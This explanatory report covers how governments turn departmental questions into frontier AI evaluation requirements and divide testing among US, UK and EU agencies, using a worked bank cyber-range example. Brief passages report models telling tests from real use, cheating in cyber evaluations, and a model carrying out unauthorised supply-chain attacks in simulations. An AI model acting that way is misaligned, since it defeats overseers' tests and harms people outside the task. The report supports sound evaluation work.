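# How governments decide what frontier AI evaluators should find out when several departments have an interest

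## What governments ask evaluators, and why several departments are involved

Governments test the most capable AI systems to learn what people could do with them and how well their safeguards work. Much of this testing happens before public release. The results matter to several departments because one general-purpose model can write software, explain laboratory methods and draft a convincing fraudulent email. A cyber defence agency and a health ministry may want to examine the same model at the same time, for largely unrelated reasons. Someone has to collect their questions and decide which ones the testers will investigate.

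### The basic terms

A *frontier AI system* is a general-purpose AI model, or a product built on one, at or near the highest capability available at the time. One example is a chat assistant that runs on its maker's newest model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from the system, which adds other parts such as a chat window. Evaluators need to know which one they are testing, because a model with tools and internet access can do things the model alone cannot.

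There is less agreement on where the frontier begins. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training for models that pose "systemic risk". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses that figure as one of two working tests for "frontier". A definition based on capability keeps up with the technology better than a fixed number does, but it is harder to apply and leaves more room to argue about which models count.

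An everyday example illustrates the other terms. A taxi firm thinking of buying a new type of car must sign the order or drop it on Monday, so it writes to a garage asking it to find out by Friday whether the brakes hold on a wet hill. That letter is a *requirement*: a written statement of what an evaluator must find out, for whom, by when, and for which decision. The taxi firm corresponds to the *requesting department*, the ministry or agency that needs the answer and will act on it. The garage is the *evaluator*, the team that designs and runs the test, whether inside government or under contract to it. The drive down the wet hill is the *evaluation*, which for AI means a structured test of what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The carmaker, which lends the car, is the *developer*, the company that built the AI system and grants access to it. *Frontier AI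 Auditing* (2026) also counts as developers companies that significantly extend an existing model, such as by training it further, so a government may have more than one company to approach about essentially the same model.

Unlike a carmaker, which loses a sale if it refuses the test, an AI company may lose nothing by refusing a government test if no law requires it to cooperate.

### Three evaluators

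In the United States the main evaluator is CAISI, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, which tests commercial models for national security risks under voluntary agreements. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and, as MeriTalk reported, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025; its latest name, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, follows a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which Yadav, in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, described. (CAISI serves below for all periods.)

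The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after their release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024, and it has kept its name since. Unlike the other two, it has a law to enforce, the AI Act, under which it oversees the developers of general-purpose models.

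### What each department wants to know

Seven kinds of department have an obvious interest in a new frontier model. Each would ask evaluators a different question and use the answer to make a different decision.

| Department | What it would ask about the model | What the answer would help it decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | Can it find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that government and utilities run? | Which systems to repair first, and which defenders should have the model early |
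| Health or biosecurity ministry | Does it help someone without laboratory training to make a dangerous pathogen? | Whether to press the developer for stronger safeguards |
| Energy or nuclear agency | Can it supply missing steps towards a nuclear or radiological weapon? | Which subjects the developer should block |
| Interior ministry | How much does it help with fraud and extortion, and can criminals get past its safeguards? | Where to put investigators, and what to warn the public about |
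| Finance ministry | Could attackers use it against many banks at once? | When to warn the banks, and in what order they should install repairs |
| Trade ministry | How does it compare with foreign models? | Whether to restrict exports |
| Defence ministry | What would it add to an enemy's forces, and how far could its own forces rely on it? | What to defend against, and what to buy |

Most of these interests were represented in TRAINS, the taskforce through which American agencies work together on national security tests of AI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the US AI Safety Institute chaired the taskforce when it started in November 2024, and the other members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and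 the National Institutes of Health. The Treasury and the Justice Department were not among the founding members. The taskforce covered subjects from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

Both of those have tasks under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about hacking, and it shows how many departments can have a stake in a single ability. The director of the NSA determines which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)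 helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Attorney General prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers.

All four officials care whether a model can break into a computer, but a single score would satisfy only the NSA. The Treasury would need to know which flaws the model finds and whose software they are in. CISA might want to know whether a hospital with one technician could use the model to defend itself. Prosecutors would learn more from evidence of how offenders get round the safeguards. A request to "test its cyber capabilities" covers all these questions but is too vague to serve any of the officials well.

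### Why the interests collide

These differences do harm mainly because the departments draw on the same few resources. They would do little harm if every department could test its own copy of a model, with its own experts and for as long as it liked.

The departments share the model itself, and the version that suits one of them may be useless to another. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A biosecurity ministry needs such a version to find out the most that the model could teach a novice. An interior ministry can't use a version without safeguards to find out whether fraudsters can get past them. Unless the developer prepares two versions, one ministry won't get the version it needs.

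The departments' tests also share a limited period of access. The American framework provides for up to 30 days, so a test that takes three weeks leaves little time to follow up a surprising result from another department's test.

Many governments also have too few testers to answer the questions their offices can ask. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says that CAISI has fewer staff and less computing power than the large technology companies. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

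The last shared resource is the developer's willingness to help. Companies work with CAISI by choice, and Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no compulsory licence for new models. A company that has already answered much the same question for three agencies has some reason to respond slowly to a fourth. Demand is still growing, and a senior NSA official wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Governments can test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download the files, but this still takes up the same testers' time. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

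Secrecy makes results harder to share. The NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, while CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. A result restricted to staff with security clearance is of limited use to a health ministry and no use to a community bank. Two agencies may therefore have good reason to run tests that look the same from outside.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported every year since 2011 on agencies that work in the same field. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for analysts and policymakers, gives GAO's standard definitions of those three terms.

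- *Fragmentation*: more than one agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service. American testing of AI for security risks fits this description.
- *Overlap*: agencies or programmes have similar goals, do similar things to reach them, or serve similar people. Two agencies that each test a model's hacking skills, one to protect banks and the other to protect power stations, overlap.
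- *Duplication*: two or more agencies or programmes do the same things, or provide the same services to the same people. If both agencies ran the same hacking test and sent the result to the same reader, that would be duplication.

GAO treats the three as a continuum, in which fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication. None of them is a fault by definition. For example, two American regulators have authority over certain infant carriers that also serve as car seats, because one regulates vehicles and the other regulates consumer products. Agencies told GAO that this kind of mixture of expertise can make oversight more complete. The guide's test is whether the arrangement was deliberate and is still justified. For AI evaluations, it therefore helps to use "duplication" more narrowly, to mean two agencies needlessly doing the same test for the same purpose. That definition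 leaves out useful repetition, such as a second team repeating a test to check a surprising result.

A *gap* is a question that matters to government but that no agency has the job of answering. The term is not one of GAO's three standard ones. For example, GAO found in its work on product safety that it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission should regulate some recreational boating equipment. The two agencies seldom spoke about it, so potentially unsafe products might have had no regulator.

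Gaps can occur even where agencies' work overlaps. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes 13 federal agencies with overlapping efforts against consumer scams. They had no government-wide strategy and did not collaborate on collecting data, and GAO had to recommend that they produce a single estimate of how many people scams affect. Adding a fourteenth agency would not have filled that gap, because someone had to be made responsible for answering the question.

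### What to find out, how to test it, and what to do about it

Discussions of AI testing tend to conflate what to find out, how to test it, and what to do about the result. This report focuses on the first question and covers the other two where they affect it.

The AI Security Institute lists its research areas as questions, among them "How much can AI systems assist with cyber attacks?" This is a sound research question, but a requirement would also include who needs the answer, by when and for what decision. For example, a cyber agency might ask evaluators to find out by 1 March whether a particular model can take over a hospital's network without human help, so that the agency can decide whether to warn hospitals before the model's release.

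Choosing a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scores, is a decision about how to test. Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in that field. An agency that uses such a test still has to work out which chemical danger it is responsible for and what score would change its plans.

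The third question needs an answer even when a test is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies were prepared to treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, so they released the models with additional safeguards. A government department that has not thought about this beforehand may not know what to do with the same finding. Reassuring results are not always safe to rely on either. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice.

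Good testing does not guarantee that anyone will use the result. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that the agency's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI is part of the department that formally took the decision, so organisational distance cannot explain this. Transformer's explanation is that nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

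## Turning a department's question into a test

Before starting work, an evaluator can ask which decision its result is meant to inform, though it cannot make officials act on that result. Working back from the decision is the most practical way to turn a department's worry into a test.

Suppose a finance ministry hears that a developer will release a new model on 30 June, and asks whether the model makes attacks on banks easier. That question is too vague to test. "Attacks" could mean scam emails to customers, a flood of traffic that takes down a website, or theft through the payment system, and a model may be good at one and useless at another. "Banks" covers both a global firm with hundreds of security staff and a local one with a single technician. "Easier" doesn't specify for whom or compared with what. An evaluator could even answer yes without running a test, because any model that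 writes fluent English helps somebody with a scam email, but the ministry would still not know what to do.

### From the decision to the report

The ministry should start with the decision that the test result would inform. Here, the head of financial stability has to decide by 9 June whether to warn banks about the model, so that they have three weeks to bring repairs forward. If the official would make the same decision whatever the result, the ministry should drop the request. Otherwise, the *question* should ask for the fact that would change the decision. In this case, the question is whether the model would let criminals without hacking skills take over a bank's payment system.

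The next step is the *threat model*, a short account of who does what harm, and with what help from the AI. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, argued that without detailed threat modelling evaluators cannot translate test results into assessments of risk. The ministry has to choose how the attackers get into the bank. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. The ministry picks phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks an employee, and assumes that it has worked. The attackers therefore start at an ordinary employee's computer, and the test won't measure how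 well the bank keeps people out. The attackers are a small gang who can set up an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself, but have no training in breaking into networks. An evaluator can easily imitate them by giving the model an objective and no further help.

The *capability* to measure is now fairly narrow: getting from that computer to the server that sends payments while the bank's defences respond. It has to be narrow because, as UK AISI found, a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area gives little reassurance about another.

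The *threshold* is the result at which the official would act differently. The ministry should set it before the test, since officials who wait for the score will be tempted to argue about what it means. Gangs can attack many banks, so even a low success rate is dangerous. The ministry sets its threshold at one success in ten attempts, because at that rate a gang that attacks 20 similar banks can expect to get into two of them. It also wants the same test run on the best model already on sale, to see whether the new model would make attacks easier. If the older model does just as well, the ministry should warn the banks now instead of waiting for the release.

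The evaluator chooses the *test*. A quiz about hacking would be quick, but it would not show whether a model can combine dozens of steps into an attack. A *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, would show this, but a good one takes a long time to build. UK AISI's hardest range took five months, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), far longer than the American framework's 30 days of access. A ministry that asks too late for a new range to be built will have to use an existing one. Departments should therefore write these requirements before they know which model they will apply to.

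The evaluator also needs to test the model with safeguards on, to see what the gang could do on release day, and with them off, to see what it could do after getting round them or once models that anyone can download catch up. The NCSC, drawing on UK AISI's work, estimates that downloadable models lag by four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

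The more *confidence* the ministry needs, the more times the evaluator must run the test. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of attempts, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model exactly at the ministry's threshold, with *p* = 0.1, would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures don't show that a model is below the threshold. It takes 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%, so the ministry asks for 30 runs. Repeating the test only reduces the role of luck, and thirty failures on one simulated network are still weak evidence about a bank whose network is different.

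The amount spent on each attempt matters as much as the number of runs. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The spending limit for each attempt should therefore reflect what a gang would spend, not what the evaluator has left. Someone also has to read the records of the runs before counting the successes, because UK AISI reported the same month that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

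Finally, the *report* should answer the ministry's question on its first page, with the test conditions next to the answer. In 2024 UK AISI described a practice it called preregistration, in which its staff drafted the report, including the kinds of headline claim they expected to make, before they started work on the model. A ministry could read such a draft and check whether any of the possible headlines would help it decide. When UK AISI published its first report on AI trends in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the findings came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk. The finance ministry would still have to supply some knowledge of its own, since it is better placed than the evaluator to judge how real banks compare with the simulated one.

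### The requirement on one page

After these steps, the ministry can instead ask whether the new model, working for someone with no hacking skills, can get from an employee's computer to the payment server of a defended, mid-sized bank within three days and for $1,000, at least one time in ten. The template below gives the remaining details. The dates, sums and thresholds are illustrative.

| Field | What the department writes | The finance ministry's entry |
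|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | Who will act, on what, and when | Head of financial stability, who decides by 9 June whether to warn banks before the release on 30 June |
| Question | One question whose answer could change the decision | Can the model get from an employee's computer to the payment server of a simulated mid-sized bank? |
| Conditions | The attacker's skill, time and money; the state of safeguards and defences | No hacking skills; three days and $1,000 per attempt; one set of runs with safeguards on and one with them off; defences that cut off a computer within an hour of an alert |
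| Threshold | The result that triggers action, and the action | One success in ten. With safeguards on: warn all banks before release. Only with safeguards off: give banks four months to finish repairs |
| Strength of evidence | How sure the answer must be, and what to do if it is unclear | 30 runs in each set, and 30 on the best model already on sale. No successes: below the threshold. Three or more: treat as reached. One or two: unclear, so brief the largest banks privately |
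| Deadline | The last day on which the answer is useful | 5 June |
| Classification | Who may read the result | Full report secret; a summary for banks' security staff |
| Model access needed | Which versions, and for how long | The release version and one without safeguards, from 6 May |
| Cost | Money and staff, with a limit | At most $90,000 in model use for 90 runs, plus staff time and changes to an existing range |

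A choice in one field limits the choices in others. The ministry would prefer a human security team to defend the simulated bank, but 90 runs of up to three days each would keep that team busy for most of a year. It uses automated defences that imitate a human team instead, and the report has to include this detail. If the substitution makes the answer useless to the head of financial stability, the ministry should pay for a smaller number of runs, use human defenders in them, and accept more doubt about the success rate.

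A completed page still needs approval and may have to compete with other departments' requests, but whoever compares them can see what each department would do with its answer.

### What happens when the conditions are missing

Without the row on conditions, two competent evaluators could give the ministry opposite answers about the same model. One might switch off the safeguards, leave the network undefended and report 30 successes out of 30, while the other might keep the safeguards on, add defenders and report none. The ministry could alarm every bank about a version of the model that criminals can't yet get, or stay silent about an ability that may be freely available by the end of the year.

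A UK AISI result shows how much can depend on these details. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range without human help. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reported that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and gave it single sign-on, protected internal traffic and software that guards individual computers. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

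AI can take over a simulated hardened network for $168, but a finance minister could not conclude from this alone that no bank is safe. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' systems. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. They still had no passwords, but they began from what the institute called "assumed compromise". UK AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately in the next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

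Other conditions worked against the models. They had no internet access and no human to steer them, and UK AISI noted that a larger budget or better supporting software might improve their results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute presented the findings as the minimum the models can do. It also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed where it had failed if given more time, more computing power or a different setup. A reader therefore can't simply discount the results because the test was artificial. Zero Energy gives the finance ministry useful evidence about what a model could do once inside a network, but not about whether a bank's security team would catch it.

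The NCSC, which had helped review the range's security design, handled the result well. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Those steps make sense even if the models do worse against live defenders.

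### How UK AISI chooses its own evaluations

UK AISI has published a good deal about how it chooses what to test. Two of its fullest accounts, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* and *Early lessons*, date from 2024 and are now out of date. Several later documents have replaced different parts of them.

In February 2024 UK AISI said it could not test every released model, so it selected those most likely to have harmful capabilities, judging by the computing power used in training and how widely accessible they would be. By October it was concentrating on systems likely to match or beat the best available. Its December 2025 trends report described a focus on the frontier language models that people are most likely to use in high-stakes applications, along with some open-source models. Open-source models have since become more prominent. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a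 joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-source model.

The list of risks has grown too. The 2024 texts covered misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute considered whether each risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to work on solutions. Other departments also influence the research. UK AISI develops its criminal misuse scenarios with the Home Office and law enforcement, and it describes its future research topics as "informed by government priorities".

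The same agenda describes a similar chain for cyber risks. The institute works with the NCSC and other specialists to identify harmful scenarios, define the abilities a model would need and the expertise an attacker would need to draw them out, and then build evaluations. The finance ministry would describe the harm to banks at the start of the chain and decide whether to warn them at the end.

In 2024 the institute used four types of test: automated questions and tasks, tests of AI agents, probing by human experts (red teaming), and studies that compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. It was also trying out three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, and a worrying result led to one or two weeks of closer work and then, if necessary, to several weeks of intensive testing. These methods remain in use, but the cyber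 tests have become far more demanding. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Zero Energy followed within eight months. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that stops a test once its results are stable enough and continues where they are still uncertain. With a tool like that, the finance ministry might not need all 90 of its runs.

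### Who should think of the questions

Departments can ask useful questions about a technology this new without predicting what it will be able to do. Even specialists misjudge that. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, Engadget reported, and two did so the first time the institute used it. A finance ministry has little hope of guessing which ability will appear next, but it knows which payment systems cannot stop for a day and how long banks take to install a repair. An evaluator is unlikely to know either. The ministry can put that knowledge in the template, and the evaluator can fill in much of the rest.

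The objection does hold for dangers that no department has thought of, so evaluators should be able to propose their own questions. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A finance ministry worried about criminals would probably not have asked whether a model might do this without being told to, even though banks depend on their suppliers' software. In 2024 the institute offered outsiders a bounty for new evaluations. Evaluators should submit their questions on the same one-page form and name a decision owner. If nobody will accept that role, the evaluator has probably found a gap that the government should know about.

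The opposite worry, that evaluators who choose for themselves will test whatever is easy to measure, is partly justified. Early cyber evaluations relied heavily on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text and a computer can mark the answer automatically. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for the risks it was modelling. UK AISI then took on a harder project, spending five months on Zero Energy.

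Even so, it has been slow to add the parts that are hardest to simulate. In February 2025, Ghanem was already calling the lack of defensive monitoring a weakness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute's ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms in April 2026, so it could not be sure how Mythos Preview would fare against a well-defended system. Zero Energy added automatic protection but still had no security team, and UK AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker. This order of work may be reasonable, since live defenders are expensive. But a bank's security team is central to the finance ministry's question, and under a written requirement the evaluator must either include defenders or tell the ministry that this part of its question remains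 unanswered.

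## Dividing the work between agencies

Once a department has written a requirement, someone has to decide which agency will carry it out, and several may be suitable. The finance ministry's question about a simulated bank could go to the national cyber agency because it concerns hacking, to an intelligence agency because the full report will be secret, or to a general AI testing centre that already has the testers and the simulated networks. Governments can divide such work by subject, classification or stage, or combine these methods.

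### Subject, classification and stage

A government that divides the work by subject gives cyber tests to a cyber agency, biological tests to a health or biosecurity agency, and nuclear tests to the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The advantage is that each agency has expertise in its subject. Nuclear scientists, for instance, know which steps in building a weapon are hard, and therefore which of a model's answers matter. But agencies can miss a danger that spans two subjects. For example, a model might know too little biology to design a pathogen but be able to break into a company that makes DNA to order and switch off the checks on dangerous sequences. The biosecurity agency would report that the model is weak at biology, the cyber agency would report that it can break into a small firm, and both might miss that it makes a pathogen easier to obtain.

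Governments can divide the work by classification, so that one agency runs the tests that need only public information and agencies with security-cleared staff run the tests that use secrets. This lets the open team hire widely and publish its methods, while few people see the secrets. But the open team may pass a model because it doesn't know that one of the model's answers is the step a weapons programme was missing, and the cleared team may not be allowed to explain what the open team overlooked. In nuclear work, a tester may need a clearance just to mark the answers, since a correct answer can itself be secret.

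The work can also be divided by stage, so that one agency sets the question, another tests the model and a third decides what to do. An evaluator that doesn't make the decision has less reason to slant its result. However, every stage has to work. If three agencies each succeed 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the whole process succeeds only 73% of the time. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds 36.6% of the time. Details can be lost between stages, such as the conditions attached to a question or the caveats attached to a result. CAISI's apparent lack of influence over the export controls on Mythos and Fable suggests that the last step can fail even within one department.

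### The American division of October 2024

The most complete American plan divided testing by both classification and subject. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Memorandum 25), Biden (2024) told the Commerce Department to lead unclassified testing of frontier models before their release. Commerce was to work through the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and cover cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as "system autonomy". Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The Energy Department would lead both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risk. Developers would take part voluntarily.

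Section 3.3 of the memorandum set the following tasks. The dates count from its signature on 24 October 2024.

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test at least two frontier models before release, if developers cooperate, for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, for autonomous malicious behaviour, and for the ability to automate the development of other models that can do these things | 22 April 2025 |
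| CAISI | Report to the president on test findings, on safeguards and on how good the test methods are | 21 July 2025, then yearly |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests of how far models could speed up cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to build the capacity for rapid nuclear and radiological tests | 21 February 2025 |
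| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Report to the president on its nuclear findings and any corrective action needed | 21 July 2025, then yearly |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy Department | Start a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 21 July 2025 |
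| Homeland Security | Supply threat information for those tests and help interpret the results | Continuing |
| Every agency that conducts or funds AI safety tests | Send the results to CAISI, within the rules on secrecy | 30 days after each test |

Biden divided the work differently for cyber and nuclear testing. Two agencies tested cyber capabilities, CAISI with public information and the NSA with classified information. One department led nuclear testing, which avoided the problem of deciding where one agency's work ends and another's begins, because it could run both open and classified tests and compare the results. The department was also supposed to test models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, with modifications that might improve their performance.

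No single agency led classified biological testing. Three agencies had seven months to write a plan for it, while the NSA had four months to build a working capability for testing on cyberattacks. Caution made sense because biological tests could be mistaken for weapons development, and the plan had to include safeguards against that. Still, health officials with classified questions about pathogens would have had more trouble finding the right office than military officials with classified questions about cyberattacks.

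The duty to send results to CAISI was meant to connect the agencies' work. It gave one agency a chance to notice when a biological result and a cyber result together indicated a more serious risk than either did alone. But thirty days is a long time in pre-release testing, so a result could arrive after the model was on sale. The secrecy rules still applied, so CAISI might not receive everything.

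Biden's national security memorandum on AI said much less about stages. Section 3.3 set the subjects of the tests but gave departments without a testing role, such as the Treasury, no stated way to ask for one. It also didn't say who would act on a worrying result. CAISI would send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, and the president would receive yearly reports. Agencies could still test models they were thinking of buying. The agencies that might use AI for the government's own national security work, rather than CAISI, were responsible for testing it for that purpose.

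### TRAINS

CAISI set up TRAINS on 20 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum, to put this government-wide approach into practice. Its founding members included the NSA, the national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, CISA and the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to NIST, members lend the taskforce their expertise, equipment and other resources. They work together to develop new tests and benchmarks, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming.

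This approach has advantages over strictly dividing subjects between agencies. A biologist from the National Institutes of Health and a network specialist from CISA can look at the same model, and together they may spot the attack on the DNA company that their agencies would miss separately. The taskforce has since grown, and NIST (2026) reported in May that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's own evaluations and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. CAISI's agreements with developers also supported testing in classified settings, which brought open and secret work closer together. By then, ExecutiveGov reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

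Pooling experts does not settle who must do a test. NIST's description of the TRAINS taskforce covers what members contribute and what they do together, but it mentions no power for the chair to assign a test to an unwilling agency or to choose between two agencies that both want it. A busy laboratory can lend the taskforce an expert for a week and still decline to build the test that another member needs. An agency that belongs to one group may also be left out of the next. CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, is absent from the White House's new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reports that experts think this absence could hamper the group's work with operators of critical infrastructure.

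### The instructions of 2025

The Trump administration kept CAISI in the lead on unclassified testing but changed what it should look for. In the June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it a new subject, foreign AI, and told it to assess how capable adversaries' systems are, who is adopting them, and whether they contain back doors or other covert, malicious behaviour. CAISI was to develop and run evaluations in coordination with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

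A month later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This appeared to conflict with Memorandum 25, which was still in force and put the Energy Department in charge of testing models for nuclear risks. The two documents could be reconciled if CAISI organised the overall evaluation and Energy ran the nuclear part, but an official who had read only one of them could have sent a nuclear question to the wrong agency.

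The plan also encouraged agencies to do more of their own testing. NIST, including CAISI, would publish guidelines to help them evaluate AI for their missions. CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they had learned. These meetings are suitable for exchanging methods but too infrequent for deciding who should test a model that the government will have for only a few weeks.

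### What remained after June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It rescinded and replaced Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". This ended the arrangements in the table above, including every agency's duty to send its results to CAISI.

Very little of the old division survives in the new text. It does not mention Commerce or CAISI, and Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary. It assigns no tests for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers. The NSA's AI Security Center now has a different role. With the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title), the Energy Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, it was to form partnerships with willing companies by 3 October 2026 to help protect their technology from theft and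 attack. These partnerships could include joint red-teaming. Agencies were to coordinate their approaches to companies "when practicable", a much weaker duty than sharing every result within 30 days.

Most of the testing in Memorandum 11 concerns AI that the government itself will use. The NSA, on behalf of the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence had until the same date to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Several officials were also to plan a test range for such work, if money was available. These methods should show whether an intelligence agency can rely on a model, but may not show whether someone outside the government could use it to make a pathogen.

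In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts disagree about how much changed. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the earlier system sent frontier testing through a civilian standards body, while the new one brings it in-house. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies. On the division of testing, Nguyen's account is closer to the text, but "in-house" needs a qualification. Memorandum 25 already made the agencies responsible for testing the AI they planned to use for national security, so Trump did not take that work away from CAISI. He removed the list of who tests commercial models for dangers to the wider public.

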